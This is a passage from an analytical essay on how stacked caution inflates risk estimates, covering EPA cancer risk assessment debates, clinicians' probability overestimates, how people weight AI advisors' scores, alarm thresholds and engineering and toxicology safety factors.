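If assessors overstated every risk by the same factor, the largest risk would still look largest. Nichols and Zeckhauser's second criticism is that the factor varies, which leads agencies to control the wrong hazards. In their example, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold, so B looks more dangerous than A.

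Suppose A and B are pesticides that do the same job, and farmers use each on half of a country's farms. A causes 20 cancers a year and B causes 10. Assessors report 40 for A and 100 for B, so the government bans B and its users switch to A.

| Policy | Cancers from A | Cancers from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban neither | 20 | 0 + 10 | 30 |
| Ban A | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Ban B | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Banning B raises the total from 30 to 40, although based on the reported figures, the government would expect it to fall from 140 to 80. If the assessors had overstated both risks tenfold, they would have reported 200 for A and 100 for B, and the government would have banned A instead. Even if nobody switches pesticides, an agency that can control only one will choose B and prevent 10 cancers instead of 20.

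Applying the same rules to every substance doesn't prevent this. If assessors always use the most sensitive animal tested, a substance tested on more species will tend to look worse, because they are picking the highest result from a larger set. Finkel, who defended much of the EPA's practice, agreed that this was a serious problem. Assessors also commonly assumed that the most exposed person lives at the boundary of a waste site, directly downwind. That is nearly accurate if someone does live there, but it greatly exaggerates the exposure if the nearest house is hundreds of yards away.

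Relying on upper bounds also biases choices against options whose risks are uncertain. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a choice between a chemical with a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and another that is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The second looks ten times as dangerous when judged by its upper bound. But its expected risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, so a cautious person who chose the first chemical would face twice the expected risk.

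There is less evidence that this has led to harmful decisions. In the 1980s, critics of a plan to cut lead in gasoline warned that it would increase emissions of benzene, a carcinogen. Assessors had extrapolated the benzene risk from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the usual concentration. Their estimate of deaths from lead covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because that group had the best data. The comparison was badly skewed against acting on lead, but it still showed perhaps 5,000 deaths a year from lead against fewer than four cancers from benzene at service stations, and the EPA went ahead with the plan. The ban on cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, may have been harmful because it led people to use more saccharin, but the risks of both sweeteners were very uncertain.

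### When the estimate leaves something out

Finkel's main reply was that a list of cautious steps doesn't prove that the final answer is too high, because some standard assumptions understate risk. Assuming that risk is proportional to dose is considered cautious, but it gave a potency nine times too low when assessors extrapolated from high doses of vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic. Enzymes in the body convert vinyl chloride into a more dangerous substance, and at high doses they are already working at full capacity. Assessors also usually add the risks from different exposures, but asbestos workers who smoked had more than three times the cancer rate that adding would predict.

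Corrections can offset each other too. For a copper smelter in Tacoma, the EPA cut its estimate of arsenic from the main stacks to about a quarter. It also found that leaks closer to the ground were about twice as large as it had thought, so the estimated effect on people's health stayed roughly the same.

Finkel thought the largest omission was the variation in people's susceptibility to carcinogens. Assessors treated everyone as equally susceptible, like inbred laboratory rats. Finkel tentatively estimated that 5% of people are about 25 times as susceptible as a typical person and 1% are about 100 times as susceptible, which makes the average risk about seven times the typical person's risk. If laboratory animals are about as susceptible as a typical person, an assessment that ignores this variation underestimates the average risk about sevenfold before other errors are considered. That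 would reduce a 32-fold overestimate to less than fivefold.

There was a little direct evidence on the net effect. Finkel cites a comparison by Allen, Crump and Shipp of 23 substances with data on both animals and people. On average, potency estimated from animals was close to potency observed in people, with errors in both directions. This was the closest the dispute came to a calibration test. But it tested potency, not exposure, and it left out every chemical that causes cancer in rodents but has never been shown to do so in people. If some of those are harmless to people, the comparison makes animal tests look more accurate than they are.

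Finkel also noted that industry overstates the cost of regulation. According to a 1974 industry study, a proposed limit on vinyl chloride in workplaces would raise the price of PVC plastic by about 80% or close the factories. Within about a year, the major producers were predicting a rise of about 5%. A regulator who relies on inflated costs will think false alarms are worse than they are, which offsets some of the overstatement of risk. But two exaggerations won't reliably cancel out, especially when different people produce them.

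### Which number is the honest one

Finkel's most important mathematical point is that when risks are skewed, a few very high values pull the average above most of the others. His shorter article from the same year gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas, in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes. The average level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five exceeded it. Someone who called 10 an exaggeration because most homes were below it would be wrong about the average.

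Uncertain risks can behave in the same way. Finkel considers a risk that is the product of three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 100. This means roughly that there is a 95% chance that the true value is between one hundredth of the median and 100 times the median. Working through the lognormal formulas gives these results:

| Estimate | Multiple of the median risk |
|---|---|
| Median | 1 |
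| 95th percentile of the risk | About 700 |
| Mean | About 2,800 |
| Three 90th percentiles multiplied | About 7,000 |
| Three 95th percentiles multiplied | About 86,000 |

The mean risk is four times the 95th percentile, so a regulator who used the 95th percentile would underestimate the average risk. Compounding is still a problem, since multiplying the 95th percentiles of the three inputs gives about 30 times the mean. But using the median instead would be a much larger error in the other direction. The result depends heavily on the extreme upper tail, which nobody has observed, and a physical upper limit on an input could greatly reduce the mean.

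Nichols and Zeckhauser also wanted regulators to use the mean. In their example, scientists give a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The mean is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the upper estimate and nearly twice the most likely one. On this point the two sides disagree less about principle than about how wide and skewed the uncertainty is.

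Finkel had doubts about taking the mean when scientists disagree about a basic theory. A chemical either has a threshold below which it is harmless or it doesn't, so the mean of estimates from the two theories fits neither case. He thought the weights given to rival theories would be subjective, and that companies would promote weak theories to bring the average down. He also thought people would want to know whether they faced a small risk for certain or a small chance of a larger one.

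For one person deciding once, Nichols and Zeckhauser have the better argument. The person either gets cancer or doesn't, and the mean risk is their chance of getting it. Finkel's distinction matters more when one mistake affects everybody. Among a million people, the first chemical in the two-chemical example would cause about 100 cancers a year. The second would probably cause none, but might cause 1,000. A government could reasonably dread the second chemical more than its average of 50 cancers suggests. Nichols and Zeckhauser were sceptical of that view, and replied that even if it is right, the government should weigh the extra dread when it decides, and not overstate the probability.

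Finkel also argued that every summary of an uncertain quantity involves a value judgment. Using the 95th percentile in effect treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate, because the chances of the two errors are 5% and 95%. Using the median treats them as equally bad. This is a fair reply to the view that a middle estimate is purely scientific. It also shows how easily caution can be counted twice, since an assessor who reports the 95th percentile has applied a ratio of 19 before the regulator applies one. Finkel accepted that regulators sometimes mistook upper bounds for central estimates and then added more caution, but he considered this a problem of education, not a flaw in the upper bounds.

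### Caution as a stated policy

If the problem is that managers don't know how much caution they have been given, one remedy is to tell them. The 1994 National Academies appendix calls its version of this remedy "plausible conservatism". Finkel wrote the appendix as a member of a National Research Council committee, on behalf of the members who favoured the idea.

Under this policy, the EPA would adopt the model that gives the highest risk estimate out of those that knowledgeable scientists consider plausible. It would then work out how uncertain that model's inputs are and show managers the whole range, so that they could openly choose how cautious to be. It would check the results against whatever real data existed and tell the public that the estimates were meant to be high. It would switch to a less cautious model once there was persuasive evidence, reflected in a general consensus of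 scientists.

The appendix compares this to catching a plane. A traveller who doesn't know whether the queue will take no time or 20 minutes would allow for more than the average wait, because missing the flight is much worse than waiting at the gate. That is a good reason to leave early, but whether to do so is the traveller's decision. If a friend has already added 20 minutes to the estimated journey time without telling her, and she adds another 20, she will wait longer than she meant to.

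The appendix argues in response that managers can't sensibly add their own margin to a best estimate, because only the assessors know how bad the plausible alternatives are. A standard margin would therefore be far too large for some chemicals and too small for others. This argument is persuasive for chemicals whose risks are very uncertain, and it is a good reason to show managers the upper end of the range, but it doesn't require hiding the rest. Nichols and Zeckhauser also wanted scientists to report several estimates with the probability of each, so both sides favoured giving managers more than one number.

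The committee could not agree on plausible conservatism, and a rival appendix argued for using the best available science and leaving caution to the managers. Publishing a range would not fully fix misordered priorities either. Finkel pointed out that two uncertain risks can rank one way by their medians and the opposite way by their upper bounds, so best estimates can also put hazards in the wrong order.

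### American policy now

Federal policy has since moved towards the critics. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which requires agencies' science to be "communicative of error and uncertainty" and "skeptical of its findings and assumptions". According to the law firm Carlton Fields, agencies must document how uncertainties pass through their models, and may rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions only where the law requires it. PolicyRisk's *President Orders Science Back to the Gold Standard Era* describes a further, potentially broad exception for assumptions that are otherwise "pertinent to the agency's action". The order also bars officials from presenting worst cases as likely.

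Managers don't necessarily get better estimates as a result. In April 2026 the EPA released its latest data on toxic air pollutants without estimates of cancer risk, for the first time in nearly 25 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cancer Risk Is Still There, Even If the Data Isn't* (2026). In *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), NRDC, an environmental group that has long campaigned for stricter limits, accuses the government of dismantling protections against radiation and several carcinogens. If NRDC is right, managers are becoming less cautious at the same time as assessors, and those changes multiply too. Removing a tenfold inflation from the estimates while cutting the cost ratio tenfold would lower the effective cost ratio a hundredfold.

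### What carries over to an AI advisor

An AI advisor can also be a chain of models, in which one might summarise what a caller says, a second estimate the risk, and a third look for dangers the second missed. If each raises the odds by a factor of 1.5, the nurse receives odds about 3.4 times too high. In the earlier example of 1,000 callers, one of these increases alone would not have changed any decisions, but all three together would make the nurse refer the 200 callers whose true risk is 5%.

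Unlike the EPA, a hospital can find out whether the final estimate is right. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an EPA estimate that several dozen toxic air pollutants caused at most 2,000 cancers a year, when Americans had 850,000 a year in total. Nobody could tell which cases those were, so the two sides had to argue about each assumption. A hospital can compare the advisor's estimates with what happened to several hundred patients. That comparison covers every step in the chain and everything the advisor left out, so the hospital doesn't need to keep a cautious assumption in case it offsets an unknown omission. Users of an advisor that estimates the risk of something very rare, such as a nuclear accident, would be in much the same position as the EPA.

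The EPA's main assumptions were written down, so critics could calculate the effect of each and propose a replacement. A language model has no such list, so its developers may be able to measure how much it overstates a risk without knowing which part of its training caused the overstatement.

Any hospital that uses an advisor to decide who is seen first could end up seeing patients in the wrong order. Suppose the advisor reports twice the true odds of a heart attack but estimates the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, correctly. A patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack will appear to have an 18% risk, and will go ahead of a patient with a 15% risk of sepsis. If the two conditions are equally dangerous and equally urgent, the patient at greater risk is left waiting. Raising or lowering the nurse's threshold would not correct the order.

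## What people do with an overstated risk

So far, the nurse has mostly believed the advisor's number and compared it with her own threshold. Real decision-makers have their own opinions about the patient and remember earlier warnings, and some worry about being sued. They may pass an overestimate on unchanged, add to it, or discount it.

### What clinicians already believe

Many clinicians overestimate risk even without advice from software. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. Each read short descriptions of patients and estimated the chance of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct answers from published research. The table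 gives these in brackets after the median estimates.

| Patient and disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker of 35 with fever and cough: pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Woman of 45 at a routine visit: breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Woman of 43 with unusual chest pain: poor blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
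| Man of 65 with smelly urine but no pain: urinary infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

Morgan and colleagues summarise the overestimates as 2-fold to 10-fold, but some were larger. Before the mammogram, the median estimate for breast cancer was about 20 times too high. After a positive mammogram, respondents overstated the odds by a factor of 10 to 32.

Doctors in Istanbul made similar errors. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 414 family physicians about six diseases, using cases adapted from the American ones. The median estimate was too high at all 18 points, and more than ten times too high at 13 of them. For example, the doctors put the risk of cervical cancer before a smear test at 5%, while the evidence-based figure was 0.01%.

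One of the Turkish benchmarks looks wrong. The doctors gave a patient with a negative COVID-19 test a 50% chance of having the disease, and the paper gives the correct figure as 0.04%. The patient's risk before the test was about 50%, so for 0.04% to be right, the test would have to miss fewer than 1 in 2,000 infections, and swab tests miss far more. The doctors' estimate was probably still too high, but by much less than the paper suggests.

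Fear of missing a disease doesn't explain all of this. Both surveys included a question about an unnamed disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, with a test that detects every case and gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people tested, 1 has the disease and about 50 others also test positive, so a positive result means a risk of about 2%. The median answer in both countries was 95%. Respondents had no reason to fear an unnamed disease, so they were probably misreading the test's accuracy as the patient's risk.

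That mistake can't explain the estimates before testing, which Morgan and colleagues consider the main source of the error. Caution may have raised some of those estimates. But the American respondents also gave a 20% chance of infection to a man with no pain, and few doctors would worry much about missing that. The very high multiples for cancer may partly reflect how people use small numbers. A doctor who thinks a cancer is unlikely may say 5% without considering that the answer could be 0.01%.

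### Overestimates, low thresholds and lawsuits

After a negative chest X-ray, 72.5% of the American respondents would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia. If they believed the median estimate, a 50% risk of pneumonia, prescribing was justified as long as they considered leaving pneumonia untreated at least as bad as giving antibiotics unnecessarily. If they had known that the risk was 10% to 19%, they would have had to consider it about four to nine times as bad.

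A quarter of the respondents put the risk at 30% or lower, and slightly more than a quarter would not have prescribed. If these were mostly the same people, a rough guess is that the threshold for prescribing was around 30%, which implies mild caution, with a cost ratio of 2.3. But the median respondent also overstated the odds by a factor of 4 to 9, so the effective cost ratio would be between 10 and 21. A doctor like this would prescribe antibiotics once the true risk reached 5% to 9%, while believing that the threshold was 30%.

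The guess could be wrong, because the published totals don't show whether the people with low estimates were the ones who withheld antibiotics. But whether it is right affects how much an accurate advisor could achieve. On learning that the risk was 15%, a doctor with a threshold of 30% would stop prescribing, while one with a threshold of 10% would continue.

Fear of being sued is another explanation, and it can look exactly like a low threshold. Suppose two nurses, Beth and Carol, each correctly put a patient's risk at 6% and send him in. Beth considers a miss 20 times as bad as a needless trip. Carol considers a miss 10 times as bad for the patient and adds another 10 for the possible damage to her own career.

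Beth and Carol both send the patient in at 4.8%, so the hospital could tell them apart only by changing who bears the blame. If it promised to defend Carol against any claim, she would keep the patient at home, while Beth would still send him in. Carol's caution puts patients through needless trips, partly to protect Carol herself from harm.

Only 31 of the 553 American respondents had ever been sued for malpractice. A doctor can fear a lawsuit without having faced one, so this figure is weak evidence of how many practise like Carol.

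### When overruling the advice is costly

An AI advisor can increase that fear. If Carol keeps a patient at home and he has a heart attack, she may have to explain herself, which will be harder if the hospital's records show that the software told her to send him in. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this situation mathematically. In the model, advice affects both what people believe about the risk and how bad a mistake will be for them.

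The change to the threshold formula is small. As before, *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Let *D* be the extra cost to the nurse of a miss that happens after she overrules a recommendation to send the patient in. Sending him in still has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, but waiting now costs *p* × (*M* + *D*). The two are equal when

*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M* + *D*) = 1 / (1 + *r* + *δ*)

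where *δ* is *D* divided by *F*. With a cost ratio of 10 and a *δ* of 10, the threshold falls from 9.1% to 4.8%, but only for patients whom the advisor wants sent in.

If the nurse knows nothing that the advisor doesn't, a calibrated advisor with the right threshold does no harm here, because she would have followed it anyway. It can do harm when she knows something more. Suppose the advisor correctly reports a 12% risk for the man with chest pain and recommends the emergency department. The man then tells the nurse that the pain began after he lifted a heavy box, which halves the odds and lowers his risk to 6.4%. At her ordinary threshold, she would keep him at home. But because overruling the software carries an extra burden, she sends him in, and what he told her doesn't change the decision.

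Inflated advice makes this worse in a way that the nurse can't fix by judging the risk better. For the 200 callers in the earlier example whose true risk is 5%, an advisor that triples the odds reports 13.6% and recommends sending them in. Even if the nurse knows about the inflation and corrects it perfectly, so that she believes 5%, she still sends in all 200, because 5% is above her threshold of 4.8%. Her effective cost ratio is still *r* + *δ*, which is 20, when it should be 10. If she instead takes the advisor's numbers at face value, the ratio is *k* × (*r* + *δ*), or 60.

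People could in principle also face an extra penalty for ignoring advice to wait, but McLaughlin and Spiess argue that this penalty is usually smaller. A needless test may draw a complaint from an insurer, but it rarely leads to a malpractice suit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant is unlikely to find out, since nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. The model therefore predicts that people will follow cautious advice more closely than relaxed advice.

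McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that a recommendation containing real information can still be worse than none if fear of overruling it leads people to ignore enough of what they know. They suggest recommending the cautious option less often, or withholding the score when it is close to the threshold and offers little guidance.

The argument from lawsuits and audits rests on how institutions work, and McLaughlin and Spiess did not measure how large *D* is. They also offer a psychological reason, that people dislike losses more when they could have avoided them by following a recommendation. The research they cite provides some support. Albright's study of bail decisions found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw algorithmic risk scores gave risk too much weight relative to other relevant factors.

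### Counting the same evidence twice

A nurse can also count a piece of evidence twice, which is a different error from counting a cost twice. Suppose callers with chest pain have odds of 1 to 50 of an emergency, and pain that spreads to the arm triples those odds. The advisor takes the arm pain into account and correctly reports a risk of 5.7%, or odds of 3 to 50. The nurse has also heard about the arm pain, treats it as new evidence, and triples the odds again to 9 to 50, or 15%. Her odds are now three times too high, although the advisor was calibrated and nobody was being cautious.

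Counting the same evidence twice can also make the nurse too relaxed. If a normal heart tracing divides the odds by 3, a patient whose odds were 1 to 3 has a 10% risk after the tracing. A nurse who counts the tracing twice will put the risk at 3.6% and keep him at home. Allowing twice for the harm of a missed diagnosis always makes a decision more cautious, but counting evidence twice pushes the estimate too far in whichever direction the evidence pointed.

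In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out when correlation neglect makes AI advice harmful. In their model, a person and an AI system each estimate an unknown quantity from some of the clues about it. The person then commits correlation neglect by combining the two estimates as if they had no clues in common. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already had.

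The result depends on how precise each source is. Precision here is 1 divided by the variance of the source's errors. Let *τ*₀ be the precision of what everyone knew at the start, *τ*H that of the person's clues and *τ*A that of the AI's, and let *T* be the sum of all three. The person's average squared error is 1 / (*τ*₀ + *τ*H) without the AI. With it, the error is

1 / *T* + 2*λτ*A / *T*²

The second term is the penalty for overlap. If less than half of the AI's clues are old news to the person, even a weak AI improves the estimate. If more than half are, the AI helps only when

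*τ*A > (*τ*₀ + *τ*H) × (2*λ* − 1)

Amin and colleagues call the region below that line "impairment", because the person would do better without the advice. For example, if *τ*₀ and *τ*H are both 1, the person's error without advice is 0.5. An AI with a precision of 0.4 would reduce the error to 0.42 if it shared no clues with the person. With an overlap of 70%, it would raise the error to 0.51. An AI three times as precise would reduce the error to 0.48 at the same overlap.

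This model treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, so it contains no caution. The overlap between the advisor's information and the nurse's could easily be large in a clinic where the software reads the same notes as the nurse. A calibration check would not find the problem, since the advisor's numbers are right and the nurse makes the error. Removing caution from the advisor's estimates wouldn't help either. The nurse needs to know which facts the advisor has already used.

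### How far people move towards a score

All of this assumes that people respond to the advisor's number. In experiments they do, though usually by less than they should.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, now an old model, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates. Participants could also look things up online. In the first experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the exact probability. In the second, 2,000 people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The table gives the results of the second experiment and, for comparison, the accuracy of the AI alone.

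| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People see no AI probability | 68.9% |
| People see the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People see one of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 72.5% |
| AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |

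The advice helped, but people who saw it did slightly worse than the AI alone. They did worse on statements the AI was confident about, because they overruled it too often.

The researchers also estimated how much weight people gave to each source by modeling the log odds of a person's final belief as a weighted sum of the log odds from the AI and from the person's own information. If the two sources are independent, both weights should be about 1. The participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and themselves 1.6, so their main error was overconfidence in their own information. In an earlier study of radiologists, the weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologist, which suggests that the radiologists judged their own skill fairly well but distrusted the AI.

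These weights indicate how much an AI's inflation might affect what the person believes. If the AI's weight is *b* and the person's own view of the case stays the same, inflating the odds by a factor of *k* multiplies the odds the person believes by *k* to the power *b*. A tenfold inflation would become 6.3-fold for the fact-checkers and 1.8-fold for the radiologists. With a cost ratio of 10, the effective ratio would be 63 for the fact-checkers and 18 for the radiologists, compared with 100 for someone who took the AI's number at face value.

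A radiologist who gives the AI a weight of 0.26 discounts correct and exaggerated warnings equally, without telling them apart. If a scan really did multiply the odds of cancer by ten, the radiologist would respond as if it multiplied them by only 1.8. Giving the AI little weight therefore limits the damage from a bad advisor but also loses most of the benefit of a good one.

Even a calibrated advisor won't fully correct people who already overestimate risk. Suppose a doctor thinks the patient with the negative X-ray has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and the advisor correctly reports 15%. If the doctor settles halfway between the two in log odds, the doctor's estimate becomes 30%, which is roughly the point at which the American respondents seem to have prescribed antibiotics.

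Loan specialists also underused a good score in a trial. In *Calibrated Coarsening* (2025), Dreyfuss and Hoong had 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years of experience, decide whether to approve simplified versions of real loan applications. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions and earned 10 cents for every correct one. The AI had access to everything in the application, so the specialists had no useful information that it lacked.

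Without the AI, they were right 68% of the time, barely better than the 66% they would have achieved by approving everybody. With the AI's exact estimate of the chance of repayment, they were right 70% of the time, a gain too small to rule out luck. Always following the AI would have made them right 82% of the time.

The specialists were right more often, 74% of the time, when the screen showed only whether the AI's estimate was above or below 50%. A specialist who has doubts about an applicant may dismiss an estimate of 55% as weak support. "Above 50%" could also mean 95%, so it looks stronger and the specialist is more likely to follow it.

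The yes-or-no message worked well only with the right cutoff. With a cutoff of 70%, which a cautious lender might choose, accuracy was 67%, about the same as with no AI. With a cutoff of 30%, it was 69%. So a plain yes-or-no message can persuade people to follow good advice, but if a hospital based the message on inflated risks, its nurses would probably follow bad advice too.

The fact-checkers did as well with the AI's output simplified to three possible probabilities as with the exact probability. They could look up things the AI didn't know, which may be why the two results differ.

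Dreyfuss and Hoong also checked whether the specialists' errors came from their beliefs or their thresholds. The bonuses made both kinds of mistake equally costly, so the specialists should have approved a loan whenever they thought repayment was more likely than not. Most of them did, so their errors came from wrong beliefs rather than a poor threshold. Decision-makers like these would act on an overestimate to the extent that they believed it. However, neither experiment made a miss costlier than a false alarm, so neither shows how people combine AI advice with their own caution.

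### Learning to discount

If people give an advisor too little weight, its developers may be tempted to exaggerate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much a designer would exaggerate if they assumed that people will always respond to a given number in the same way. To get the most correct answers, this designer would report 100% whenever the real probability was 75% or more, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less.

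Exaggeration would at first raise predicted accuracy to 74.7%, from 73.5% with honest probabilities. Once people had learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly lower than with honest probabilities. These are predictions from the first experiment, since no participants saw exaggerated scores.

The loss is permanent because the exaggeration destroys information. Someone who sees 100% can't tell whether the original figure was 75% or 99%, however well they understand the system. An advisor that triples all the odds does less lasting damage, because a nurse who knows about the tripling can undo it. If the advisor instead showed 95% for everyone whose risk was above 30%, she could not recover the original figures.

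Learning to discount also requires feedback. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, but a nurse who sends a patient to hospital may never hear what happened to him. Even if she hears that he was fine, she may conclude that the doctors treated him in time. Staff who don't notice false alarms can't learn to discount the advice, so the inflation could continue to have its full effect for years.

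When people do learn to discount an overstated risk, the habit may outlast the overstatement. Andy, the man with the umbrella, would have learned to leave it at home when The Weather Channel's inflated forecasts gave a 20% chance of rain. If he kept doing so after the channel had corrected most of the bias, when a 20% forecast meant a real chance of 14% to 18% in two regions, his expected loss would be 14 to 18, compared with 10 for carrying the umbrella. Similarly, if a hospital recalibrates its software without telling the nurses, they could keep discounting its estimates of heart attack risk.

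### Alarms and the people who check them

Many systems sound an alarm when the estimated risk passes a threshold, rather than showing a probability, and a person then checks whether the danger is real. Signal detection theory, which treats an alarm as a cutoff on noisy evidence, can show how overstating the risk affects the combined performance of the system and the person.

Suppose 1,000 people call the advice line and 50 have an emergency. The advisor turns each caller's symptoms into a score, *x*. For callers without an emergency, the scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For callers with one, the curve is the same shape but centred on 2. This advisor ranks callers well, with an AUC of 0.92. Dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other gives e^(2*x* − 2), so the true odds of an emergency for a caller with score *x* are

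(50 / 950) × e^(2*x* − 2)

The alarm sounds when the reported odds reach 1 to 10, the nurse's usual threshold. If the advisor inflates the odds by *k*, this happens at a score of

*x* = 1.32 − ½ ln *k*

More inflation therefore lowers the cutoff. Suppose the nurse has time to check 150 alarms, picks them at random, and recognises every emergency she checks.

| Inflation factor | Alarms | Emergencies among them (of 50) | Share of alarms that are real | Emergencies the nurse finds |
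|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 126 | 38 | 30% | 38 |
| *k* = 3 | 254 | 45 | 18% | 26 |
| *k* = 10 | 459 | 48 | 11% | 16 |

The alarm with the most inflation is the most dangerous when a nurse with limited time uses it, because she never reaches 34 of the 50 emergencies. The same alarm looks safest when the software is tested alone, because misses fall from 12 to 2, so a developer who ran only that test would conclude that the extra caution had worked.

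The nurse may also stop responding even if she has time to check everything. Suppose checking means sending the patient in, and count each false alarm as 1 unit of harm and each miss as 10. Once *k* is a little above 15, fewer than 1 in 11 alarms are real, and acting on them does more harm on average than ignoring them. With *k* = 20, the alarm sounds for 591 callers, including 49 of the 50 with emergencies. Acting on every alarm would result in about 549 units of harm, and ignoring them all would result in 500. If those were her only two options, a sensible nurse would ignore the alarm. A calibrated alarm would have reduced the total to 213.

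Showing the nurse the scores would solve much of this. The inflation leaves the callers in the right order, so if she checked the 150 with the highest scores, she would find about 39 emergencies whether *k* was 1 or 20.

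## When caution is stacked on purpose

Several layers of caution can be reasonable. Engineers, for example, add one margin for uncertainty about materials and another for uncertainty about loads, without double counting. The stacking is intended if somebody chose the total, each layer covers a different source of error, and people later in the process know what the earlier layers added.

The hospital that put a cost ratio of 10 in its advisor's prompt and also trained its nurses to act at 9.1% meets none of these conditions. Nobody there chose the effective ratio of 100, both layers cover the harm of a missed emergency, and the nurses don't know about the prompt. A hospital that wanted a ratio of 30 could triple the advisor's odds and tell the nurses. But since both layers would cover the same harm, it would be simpler to lower the nurses' threshold to 1/31, or 3.2%. The decisions would be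 the same, and the nurses would still see the true probabilities.

### A second check or a second margin

Suppose the advice line uses a check that misses 10% of emergencies and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other callers. The hospital wants to miss fewer emergencies, so it adds another check with the same error rates, based on different information. The original check might use symptoms and the new one a heart tracing. If their errors are independent and either check can send a caller in, then

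share of emergencies missed = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

share of other callers sent in = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

The hospital could also get misses down to 1% by lowering the cutoff on its existing check, but this would cause many more false alarms. If the scores follow two bell curves, as in the earlier alarm example, a 10% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate put their centres 2.56 standard deviations apart. To miss only 1% of emergencies, the cutoff has to be 2.33 standard deviations below the centre of the emergency curve. That is 0.24 standard deviations above the centre of the other curve, so 41% of callers without an emergency would set off the alarm.

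| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 10% |
| One check with a lower cutoff | 1% | 41% |
| Two independent checks, either can send a caller in | 1% | 19% |
| Two independent scores added together, with one cutoff | 1% | 10% |
| Two checks that share half their errors, either can send a caller in | 5% | 15% |
| Two independent checks that must agree | 19% | 1% |

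The new check gives a better trade-off because a heart tracing can separate two callers who have the same score, and a lower cutoff can't. The benefit depends on the two checks making different errors. A second language model that reads the same notes as the first may make many of the same mistakes, and it adds nothing if it makes all of them.

Even independent checks can add up to too much caution. An alarm from either check multiplies the odds of an emergency by 9 (0.9 / 0.1), and an all-clear divides them by 9, so a caller who sets off one check and passes the other has the same risk as the average caller. Whether to send in such callers depends on how common emergencies are. The table gives the total cost for 1,000 callers when the cost ratio is 10.

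| Rule | 5.2% have an emergency | 12% have an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 147 | 208 |
| Two checks, either can send a caller in | 185 | 179 |
| Two checks that must agree | 108 | 237 |

Where 5.2% of callers have an emergency, sending people in when either check says to is worse than having only one check, because when the checks disagree, the caller's chance of an emergency is below the 9.1% threshold. A hospital that adds a second check because it sounds safer, without working out how to combine the two, can easily end up with the wrong rule.

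### Safety factors

Engineers and toxicologists have long stacked caution on purpose. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) compares how the two fields use safety factors, which are numbers that multiply or divide an estimate to leave room for error.

An engineer designing a beam starts with cautious figures for load and strength. The usual choices are a load that the real one will exceed only 5% of the time and a strength that 95% of such beams will exceed. The engineer then multiplies the load by one factor and divides the strength by another, and the design passes if

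load × load factor ≤ strength / strength factor

If the cautious load on a beam is 100 and its cautious strength is 180, multiplying the load by 1.5 gives 150 and dividing the strength by 1.15 gives 157, so the beam passes. A beam with a cautious strength of 170 would fail, although that is 70% above the cautious load.

Some parts of these factors allow for errors in the measurements or in the engineer's model of the structure. Another part depends on the "safety class", which reflects how much people will be in or around the building. The calculation therefore accounts separately for the harm a collapse would do, so whoever measures the strength of the steel has no reason to allow for it as well.

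A public authority sets the total safety margin by approving a building code. According to Clausen and Cantwell, some safety factors have changed gradually over the years, presumably in response to events or new research, and the detailed reasons are sometimes lost. This makes a particular factor harder to justify, but it also means that experience has tested the factors together, which is how engineers use them. A structure that just meets the code counts as "just sufficiently safe", so an engineer who adds a further margin knows it is optional. The engineer can also see the load, the strength and each factor separately, though the code doesn't give a best estimate of the chance of collapse.

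Toxicologists use a similar method to find a dose of a chemical that people can safely take in. They start with the highest dose that had no harmful effect on animals and divide it by a factor for each gap in the evidence:

| Gap in the evidence | Usual factor |
|---|---|
| People may be more sensitive than the animals | 10 |
| Some people are more sensitive than others | 10, sometimes as low as 1 |
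| The study was shorter than a lifetime of exposure | Less than 10 |
| Some harmful effects were never studied | 1 to 100 |
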